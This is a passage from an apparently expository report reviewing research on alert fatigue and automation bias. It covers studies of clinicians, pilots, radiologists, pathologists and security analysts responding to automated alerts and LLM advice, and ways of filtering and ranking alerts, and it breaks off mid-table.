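False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory did not predict. Even before any alarm had sounded, students with the false-alarm-prone system tracked the target less accurately than those with the perfect one, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, recorded pilots' eye movements in a drone simulator. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that study drew pilots' attention to the raw data and away from their other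 tasks.

The effect might have arisen because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tried to remove this difference. Before each blurred image, sixty students saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". They then searched the image for the digit 3 and learned whether they had been right.

Whether the green cues were 75% or 95% accurate made no detectable difference to how much students followed the red ones. But when red cues were 75% accurate instead of 95%, students showed no reliance on the green cues, even though these were right 90% of the time in both groups. In all four groups, students would have done better by following the cues alone than they did by combining them with their own judgement.

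Manzey and colleagues found no obvious crossover of this kind, although they had not designed their experiments to detect it. On balance, misses seem to reduce mainly reliance, while false alarms seem to reduce compliance and can reduce reliance too. The evidence comes mostly from small groups of students, and the size of the effect in a hospital or control room is unknown.

If it holds there, a manager who lowers the threshold to catch more cases may gain less than expected. Staff will respond more slowly to alarms and will keep checking for themselves when the system raises no alarm. The extra checking takes time but may catch some cases the system misses.

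### Overload and desensitisation in primary care

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation, using records from a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records covered 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) from January 2010 to June 2013. They contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug allergies and interactions. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year.

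If overload was the cause, clinicians would be expected to accept fewer alerts when they had more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more uninformative alerts. The researchers could not judge over a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. A repeat was an alert the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

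Clinicians' acceptance of reminders did not vary with their number of patients or visits. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept each reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. Clinicians with sicker patients accepted fewer reminders too, though this result was no longer quite statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

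If desensitisation was the cause, acceptance of a new reminder should peak early and then fall. Ancker and colleagues had enough data on six new reminders, and only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed this pattern. Its acceptance probably fell because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. The researchers concluded that their results fitted overload from complicated work and uninformative alerts, and found no evidence of desensitisation.

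Both parts of that conclusion are open to doubt. Clinicians who already dismissed most of their thousands of reminders out of habit might treat a new one the same way from its first day, leaving no early peak to observe. The researchers acknowledge that heavy exposure may have hidden an effect. They also cite a trial of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for research, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. A similar decline might occur within a single session when a person approves one command after another from an AI agent.

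The 30% drop may not show overload either. Clinicians typically received 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician accepted the same number per visit however many appeared, going from 3.2 reminders to 4.2 would cut the acceptance rate by 24%. That is within the 95% confidence interval for the measured drop (18% to 40%), so the extra reminders might have been less useful without making clinicians worse at judging the rest.

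It is also hard to tell why clinicians override repeated reminders. Clinicians who had overridden the first instance of a reminder overrode later ones for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted the first. Some had probably stopped reading the reminders, but others may have known that the patient still didn't want the recommended vaccine.

A randomised trial by Janet Baseman and colleagues gives cleaner evidence of overload. Health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text, and each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. This drop is not just an arithmetic effect of the higher message count, because the trial measured memory for a particular message.

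### Complaints about wearable monitors

Wearable monitors measure patients' vital signs continuously, while nurses on a general ward usually measure them every four to six hours. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of these devices from 19 countries. Of the 48 studies that examined alerting, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Yet 33 of the 39 studies on early recognition of deterioration found a benefit. The same device can therefore detect illness sooner and burden the staff who respond to it.

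The negative effects reported in the 30 studies included ignored alarms, but also interruptions, lost trust and extra work, so not all of them found alert fatigue in the sense of a declining response. Staff in some hospitals disabled alarms or avoided using them because of earlier experience. Studies with positive results consistently described someone managing the alerts, for example by adjusting thresholds.

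Shaw and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, many of which were small pilots at a single site. The count of 30 out of 48 shows that the complaint is common, but it does not measure how many patients were harmed.

### High override rates and good judgement

Clinicians override alerts from prescribing software at some of the highest rates on record. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of drug alerts. In the New York health centres, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of alerts about drug allergies and interactions.

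The main objection to treating such figures as evidence of fatigue is that people may be right to override the alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed patients' charts to judge whether each override was appropriate. The results vary greatly by type of alert.

| Type of drug alert | Share of overrides judged appropriate, lowest to highest study |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 83–100% |
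| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 12–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 14–57% |

For allergy and duplicate alerts, the objection is largely right. Légat and colleagues explain that allergy software often warns about whole families of related drugs and relies on records that confuse true allergies with side effects. A doctor may also know that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble.

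The objection is much weaker for alerts about drug interactions, kidney function and older patients. Results for these alerts vary widely, probably partly because each research team wrote its own criteria for judging overrides. Experts within a study agreed closely, but two teams might still have judged the same override differently.

Inappropriate overrides were also associated with more harm. One intensive care study that Poly and colleagues describe found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Some of that gap could reflect sicker patients, but it suggests that the experts' judgements had some validity. Légat and colleagues found only one study that reported outcomes for allergy alerts, and it found that injuries after overrides were infrequent.

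Even when only a small share of overrides are inappropriate, there can be many of them. In one study, clinicians at a hospital and 36 primary care practices overrode 128,157 allergy alerts over three years, and experts judged 94% to 96.5% of the overrides they examined appropriate. If those rates hold for all the overrides, between about 4,500 and 7,700 were inappropriate.

Dismissing a whole class of alerts can be unwise even if nearly every dismissal is right. In the earlier camera example, 4% of alerts were true, and a phone call was worthwhile if the chance of a true alert was above about 1%. Dismissing every alert unread would therefore be a bad policy, even though the guard would be right 96% of the time.

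Differences in override rates between patients hint that physicians use some judgement when responding to alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers 102,887 drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department, where physicians overrode 64%. They overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill. Physicians may have taken more care when the stakes were higher, but the alerts for sicker patients may also have been more useful.

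The alerts in Seoul appeared beside the order without interrupting it, and the researchers counted an override whenever the physician completed the order without making the relevant change. These data therefore don't distinguish physicians who never noticed the alert from those who read it and disagreed.

### Data that would separate fatigue from good judgement

To judge whether reviewers are overriding the right alerts, an organisation needs to know which alerts were true as well as how many were overridden. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 alerts, 200 of them true, and each overrides 800, a rate of 80%. One dismisses 40 true alerts and 760 false ones, and so catches 160 of the 200 true cases. The other dismisses 160 true alerts and 640 false ones, and so catches only 40 true cases, which is no better than chance.

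Experts can estimate these figures by judging a random sample of accepted and dismissed alerts without knowing what the reviewer decided. If they examine only the dismissals, they cannot calculate what share of true alerts the reviewer caught. When true alerts are rare, the sample has to be large or include seeded tests.

Reviewers may sort alerts poorly because of fatigue, but also because they lack training or the evidence needed to decide. Fatigue implies a decline, so identifying it requires following the same reviewers over time and checking that the alerts have stayed comparable. Légat and colleagues cite a study of two medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Doctors may have become less attentive, or the alerts may have become less useful.

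An experiment could separate the causes more directly. An organisation could randomly assign some reviewers to receive extra false alarms while giving all reviewers the same true alerts. Any difference between the groups in how many true alerts they caught would be an effect of the false alarms. Varying the total number of alerts while keeping the share of true ones constant would test overload instead. Either trial could use past cases, since live emergencies are poorly suited to this kind of experiment.

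Records of what reviewers looked at and how long they took can add evidence, but they need careful interpretation. An experienced reviewer may recognise a familiar false alarm in two seconds, and a tired one may leave an alert open for a minute without reading it. Stated reasons are also weak evidence on their own. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding drug alerts, but Poly and colleagues note that nobody had confirmed the monitoring took place. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends tracking these measures together with the number of alerts each role receives and what happens to patients afterwards. A hospital could start by checking whether anyone ordered the blood test after a "will monitor" override.

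## How reviewers come to accept wrong alerts

Reviewers can also accept an alert that the evidence contradicts. In a 1998 study by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots in a flight simulator saw a false warning of an engine fire. They shut the engine down although its instruments read normal, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

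Anchoring is one of several causes of automation bias. The first answer a person sees pulls their later judgements towards it. A nurse who reads "high risk of sepsis" before examining a patient starts from that answer and may adjust it too little, even after a proper examination.

An alert can also replace the reviewer's own search for evidence. A guard watching video without alerts has to work out what a person is carrying. Once the software has boxed the object and labelled it "gun", the guard may look only long enough to see that it is dark and roughly the right shape.

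Disagreeing with an alert can also feel riskier than agreeing. A reviewer who accepts a false alert can put some of the blame on the AI, but dismissing a true one leaves a record of an ignored warning. The fear has some basis, since mock jurors in a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it.

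The right remedy depends on why reviewers accept wrong alerts. For instance, asking them to judge a case before they see the alert should reduce anchoring on it, but won't make them less afraid of blame.

### Complacency and automation bias

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished complacency from automation bias in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants, even if nothing goes wrong. It appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias appears in decisions, when someone follows a wrong recommendation or does nothing because no recommendation came.

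Automation complacency and automation bias overlap, because a complacent operator will also miss problems that the machine doesn't announce. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to how people divide their attention, and found them in experts and novices. They also described people who looked at the contradicting data and still followed the machine, apparently without taking in what they saw. A log showing that a reviewer opened the evidence therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer weighed it.

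Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the solution is retraining, which does not address every cause. A radiologist who has a minute for each scan and spends most of it on the spots the software has marked may miss a tumour elsewhere, even without particularly trusting the software.

### The flight-simulation experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding laboratory experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it and several follow-ups. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said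 the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 3.9 wrong instructions followed | No instructions |
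| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. It added about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and removed about 6 on the 12 it got wrong. If students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping overall once about a fifth of its outputs were wrong, but they would probably have trusted it less at that error rate.

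The students who followed wrong instructions most often tended to be those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. Overestimating the aid's accuracy doesn't explain these errors well, because on average the students thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

In a follow-up, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no detectable difference to how often they followed wrong instructions (commission errors) or missed unannounced events (omission errors). Neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling students that they must check every one. Students who learned about both types of error beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions instead of 3.8, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others.

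Skitka then tested whether people fail to look at the contradicting evidence or look at it and discount it. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The researchers told them how often each source was right, and varied these figures. Students generally chose whichever source was more reliable, and showed no overall preference for the computer. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station also produced no such preference.

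Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator had probably not checked the gauges. That is likely part of the explanation, but a written scenario leaves out the competing tasks and gives people reliability figures they would seldom have at work. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants made commission errors partly because they overlooked information and partly because they believed the aid's judgement was superior.

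In the car and nuclear scenarios, when one source reported a problem and the other reported none, students tended to favor the one calling for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the nuclear scenario, this preference was stronger if failing to shut down the reactor could release radioactivity. The preference favors a false alert over normal readings that contradict it, because only the alert calls for action.

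Preferring to act on an alert rather than risk a miss can be sensible if a miss is far worse than a false action. It becomes an error when the reviewer could easily have checked the alert first, or when acting does serious harm.

### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Radiologists can be just as easy to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

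| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly after a correct suggestion | Graded correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The gaps in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions overstate the harm, because the experiment compared wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% correctly on their own, about a third of their 60-point gap would come from the help of right suggestions.

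In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, so the study directly tested how people respond to a false alert.

Inexperienced readers rated these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group had only three readers, so one stubborn or suggestible reader could have changed the group's result considerably.

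Experience seems to protect people more against wrong suggestions than against problems the system doesn't report. In Mosier and colleagues' simulator study, more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report. People who have worked for years with a system that rarely fails may come to assume they don't need to look for problems themselves.

### Wrong answers from language models

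Chatbots can present wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that this strengthens automation bias, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

Doctors trained in AI still follow some of its wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

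Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The group given flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of doctors in both groups chose to consult the model.

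The average includes three cases in which the group shown planted errors received sound advice. If the errors didn't lower scores on those cases, the score on the other three fell by about 28 points.

Both groups had ChatGPT, so this trial also compares bad advice with good. Other evidence suggests that bad advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were without help.

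*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, repeated the design with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The 72 doctors received the model's recommendations, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw cues about how accurate each recommendation was likely to be scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone. Evidently, the doctors without cues had accepted some mistakes they could have caught.

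Errors were probably easier to catch in these trials than they would be in practice. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. A doctor whose model is wrong once in a hundred cases will be misled less often, but may catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

Showing reviewers the model's reasoning may not help them catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors answered once on their own, again after seeing a model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not remove the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900. A doctor whose answer stayed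 the same might also have simply ignored the model.

Doctors also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model on top of their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Teaching doctors to distrust every output would protect them from some errors, but they would lose some of this potential gain.

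### Counting judgements overturned and corrected

To find out whether advice does more harm than good, researchers need to know what reviewers would have decided without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

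A common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the sample above or below that threshold. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%, an expert changed a right answer to a wrong one that matched the AI's. In another 29, an expert changed a wrong answer to a right one after correct advice from the AI.

The 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones amount to a net loss of nine correct answers, or 1.6% of assessments. The AI still brought the estimates closer to the truth on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

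The two results are compatible because an estimate can get closer to the truth without crossing the threshold for testing. If the true figure is 28%, moving from 45% to 35% greatly improves the estimate but doesn't affect the decision about the test. A move from 26% to 24% adds little error, but it crosses the threshold and makes the decision wrong. A hospital that bought the system to decide which samples to test should therefore care more about the changed decisions than about the average error.

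An evaluation should also record whether wrong decisions came from overestimating or underestimating. Rosbach and colleagues explain that overestimating the share of tumour cells can lead a laboratory to test an unsuitable sample and get a false negative result, which may misdirect treatment. Underestimating it generally has less severe consequences.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. Advice can overturn a correct judgement only when the expert is initially right and the AI is wrong. If, for example, a quarter of the assessments met both conditions, experts would have abandoned a correct judgement in 27% of those. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of how well reviewers resist a wrong output.

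Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People asked to estimate the same image two weeks later will often give a slightly different figure, and an estimate near 25% can easily cross the threshold. The experiment had no group that did both rounds without AI, so it couldn't measure how often this happens.

Experts gave way to wrong AI advice in 19 of 280 assessments with the time limit and in 19 of 280 without it. The resulting errors averaged 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 widely varying cases in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

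The evidence that hurried experts leaned more on the AI is firmer. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Giving two independent estimates roughly equal weight is sensible if they are about equally good, but these experts also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, although by less. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which would protect them from bad advice but could also lead them to reject good advice.

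### Reviewers who resisted wrong scores

People at work sometimes resist wrong outputs better than these experiments suggest. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from a score that estimates the risk to the child. A software fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores, and the researchers later calculated the correct ones.

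Call screeners were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. This result deserves considerable weight because the screeners were making real decisions about children, and nobody had planted the errors to test them.

The screeners had a good basis for disagreeing with a score that made no sense, because they knew what the caller had alleged and could consult the county's records on the family. A reviewer who sees only the alert and a two-second video clip has much less information for judging whether the alert is wrong. The finding doesn't mean that screeners caught every wrong score.

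Knowledge of AI also affects how people respond to its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most.

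This was a survey of the general public, and wrong answers had no consequences. But it suggests that a short introductory course could increase reliance on AI among people who had been wary of it. The trial in Pakistan can't show whether it does, because every doctor in the trial had taken the course.

### Task, interface and accountability

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats automation bias as one of the risks AI poses to human autonomy. The size of the risk depends heavily on working conditions, which employers can often change.

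According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to check independently. Human checks are therefore likely to be weakest in the cases that most need them. A reviewer can confirm a low blood pressure reading in a minute, but may need an hour to establish whether an unusual login was an attack.

The interface can also make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report them. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. Sceptics of AI found more errors than people who viewed it favourably.

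Many alert systems make dismissing an alert more work than accepting it. For example, a reviewer may be able to accept an alert with one click but have to choose a reason and write a note to dismiss it. The note helps anyone who later audits the decision, but the extra work gives the reviewer an incentive to agree with the alert.

Holding people accountable reduces automation errors in some settings. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer of these errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In Mosier and colleagues' simulator study, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful people, so the study doesn't show that an employer could create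 the same feeling with a new rule.

Accountability also affects which alerts reviewers accept. If managers investigate every wrongly dismissed alert but never look at wrongly accepted ones, reviewers have good reason to accept any alert they are unsure about.

### Tired reviewers and the easiest response

Alert fatigue reduces checking, so it can't be relied on to counteract automation bias by making reviewers suspicious enough to catch false alerts. A reviewer who doesn't check tends to do whatever takes least effort. On a hospital ward, that usually means silencing the monitor. For someone supervising an AI agent, it often means clicking "approve", because a refusal stops the work and may require an explanation.

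Suppose a reviewer receives 100 alerts, 20 of them true, and correctly judges 90% of the true alerts and 90% of the false ones when checking them. Later, the reviewer tires, checks only half the alerts, and gives the rest whichever response is easiest.

| Reviewer | True alerts accepted, out of 20 | False alerts accepted, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every alert | 18 | 8 |
| Checks half and dismisses the rest | 9 | 4 |
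| Checks half and accepts the rest | 19 | 44 |

The same loss of attention leads to 11 misses if dismissing an alert is easier than accepting it, and to 44 false actions if accepting is easier. A manager who looked only at the share of true alerts accepted would think the reviewer in the bottom row had improved.

Reviewers' decisions depend on how reliable the detector is as well as on effort. In the chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the busiest students mostly stopped checking and went by how often the alarms were true. A reliable detector with an easy "accept" button would therefore make reviewers more likely to accept its alerts, both because the alerts are usually right and because accepting them takes little effort.

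## Cutting and ranking alerts before people see them

Reviewers usually check alerts when they have time, so sending them fewer can improve verification. But filtering may also remove true alerts, and reviewers cannot act on alerts they never see.

An organisation can retire an alert, merge duplicates, suppress known exceptions, rank the rest, show minor alerts without interrupting anyone, or have a second model screen the output of the first. It makes sense to consider these options roughly in that order, because an alert that should be retired doesn't need to be ranked.

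### Retiring alerts and merging duplicates

Retiring an alert saves the time staff spend on it, but means they miss every true case that nothing else would catch. A low acceptance rate is a weak reason to retire an alert. Clinicians override most drug alerts, but experts have judged many of their overrides of drug interaction and kidney alerts to be wrong. Before retiring an alert, a panel should check a sample of its overrides for cases that needed action.

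If nobody officially retires bad alerts, reviewers may start suppressing them on their own. Ndichu and colleagues describe security analysts who cope with frequent false alerts by writing blanket suppression rules, which leave blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit.

Merging alerts saves the most work when one event sets off many of them. DeepCASE, a system that Thijs van Ede and colleagues published in 2022, groups security events that occurred in similar circumstances, and an analyst then labels the whole group at once. A real attack can end up in a harmless-looking group and receive its label, and an attacker might be able to cause this by generating misleading events.

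Merging repeats over time can also hide true cases, as the eight-hour pause probably did in the Boston sepsis data. A safer rule would let an alert through during the pause if the patient's condition had changed.

### Medicines the patient already tolerates

Allergy alerts for drugs a patient has already taken safely are good candidates for suppression. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug listed as an allergy, and the rest were for related drugs.

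In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the prescribed drug before. In 52%, the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. The researchers suggest that a hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy alerts, but they did not test this.

The lower figure is easier to defend. The other 18% of alerts concerned patients with no record of receiving the drug since the allergy entry, and an earlier dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't prove tolerance, because the study examined whether patients received the drug, not what happened to them afterwards.

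The prescribers' decisions don't help much in choosing which alerts to suppress. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. They also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Such uniform rates suggest that prescribers were overriding alerts out of habit, a possibility Masud and colleagues also raise. A cautious rule would suppress an alert only if the patient had received the same drug since the allergy entry, had no recorded reaction to it, and had no history of a life-threatening reaction.

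Suppressing 52% of the alerts would cut them from about 278 a day to 133. This would save the hospital time, but prescribers accepted only 1,074 alerts all year, so they would still override about 98% of those that remained. The hospital would need to remove many more false alarms before prescribers had much reason to read each alert.

### Ranking alerts and showing minor ones quietly

Ranking removes no alerts, but a team that has time for only 100 of its 500 daily alerts never reaches the other 400. The ranking's usefulness therefore depends on how many of the true alerts it places in the first 100. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing rankings this way, with the cut-off set to the number of alerts an analyst can handle in a day.

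Many tools rank alerts by severity alone, which several surveyed studies found inadequate. A better ranking also accounts for how important the affected machine is, how its user normally behaves and what known attackers do. An organisation without an up-to-date list of its machines will benefit little from such a ranking.

Severity ratings are also useless for ranking alerts if nearly all of them are rated severe. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis of software flaws in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

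Some security systems add up small signs of trouble for each user or machine and raise an alert only when the total crosses a threshold. Vendors report large cuts in alert volume in their documentation, but Ndichu and colleagues found little peer-reviewed evaluation of the commercial products. The method could expose an attack made up of many small steps, but it would probably do worse if the attacker spread those steps over many accounts.

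Minor alerts can also appear in a side panel or a daily list. This interrupts people less, but they may never look at the alerts, and the records may not show whether they did, as with the drug alerts in Seoul. Quiet alerts are therefore best for cases that can wait or that do little harm if missed.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have done something similar with reports of security flaws. Since 26 October 2026 they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports. This reserves the private channel for serious flaws. But if someone underrates a dangerous flaw and posts it publicly, attackers can read about it before there is a fix.

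### What security teams have measured

Ndichu and colleagues divide the screening of security alerts into four stages. Filtering removes probable false alarms before an analyst sees them, and triage ranks what is left. Correlation then links alerts that may belong to one attack, such as alerts about a phishing email, a login with a stolen password and a large upload. Finally, a language model can summarise the incident and help the analyst investigate it.

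An early filter that scores alerts one at a time could remove alerts that the later correlation stage needs, because each alert in that example might look harmless by itself.

Only 9 of the 87 main studies in the survey used data from real security operations.

| Stage | Studies with field data | Main field results |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 of 11 | DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by 90.53%; a second system cut false positives by 53%; a third caught 99.598% of highly critical alerts |
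| Triage | 2 of 26 | One system cut the false-alarm rate by 31% |
| Correlation | 0 of 30 | None |
| Generated summaries | 2 of 20 | Novice analysts worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate with Microsoft's Security Copilot |

Four of the nine field studies share authors with the survey, including the studies that reported the 53%, 99.598% and 31% figures. The survey discloses this, and colleagues without a conflict graded the evidence. Microsoft ran the Copilot trial on its own product, and the 149 participants knew whether they had the tool. DeepCASE is therefore the strongest of these results, though it also needs careful reading.

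DeepCASE underestimated the risk of fewer than 0.001% of cases, but even that error rate could matter if attacks are rare. In one operations centre that other researchers measured, real attacks accounted for only about 0.01% of daily alerts. If DeepCASE's data were similar and every underestimated case was an attack, the system could have underrated up to a tenth of the attacks. At that base rate, cutting alerts by 90% without removing any attacks would still leave only about one real attack per thousand alerts.

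According to the survey, filters in production typically must suppress fewer than 2% of real threats. A team would struggle to confirm by sampling that its filter meets this limit. Suppose the team receives 100,000 alerts a day, ten of them from real attacks, and its filter removes 90,000 alerts and 2% of the attacks. The filter would hide one attack every five days, but an analyst who checked 1,000 suppressed alerts a day at random would find one about every 15 months. The team could test the filter much faster by planting known attacks.

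Many filters also learn from analysts' past decisions. If tired analysts dismissed true alerts, a filter may learn to suppress similar ones, and then nobody will see those alerts and correct the mistake.

### Why silence looks like an all-clear

In selective prediction, an AI system withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong and leaves those judgements to a person. Designers usually assume that the person will then decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025, revised 2026).

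The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each has its own treatment. An AI system scored each cause from 0 to 100.

Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, they replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". To imitate an imperfect filter, they also withheld a few correct scores, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

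The results below cover only the judgements for which the researchers had marked the AI's score for withholding.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
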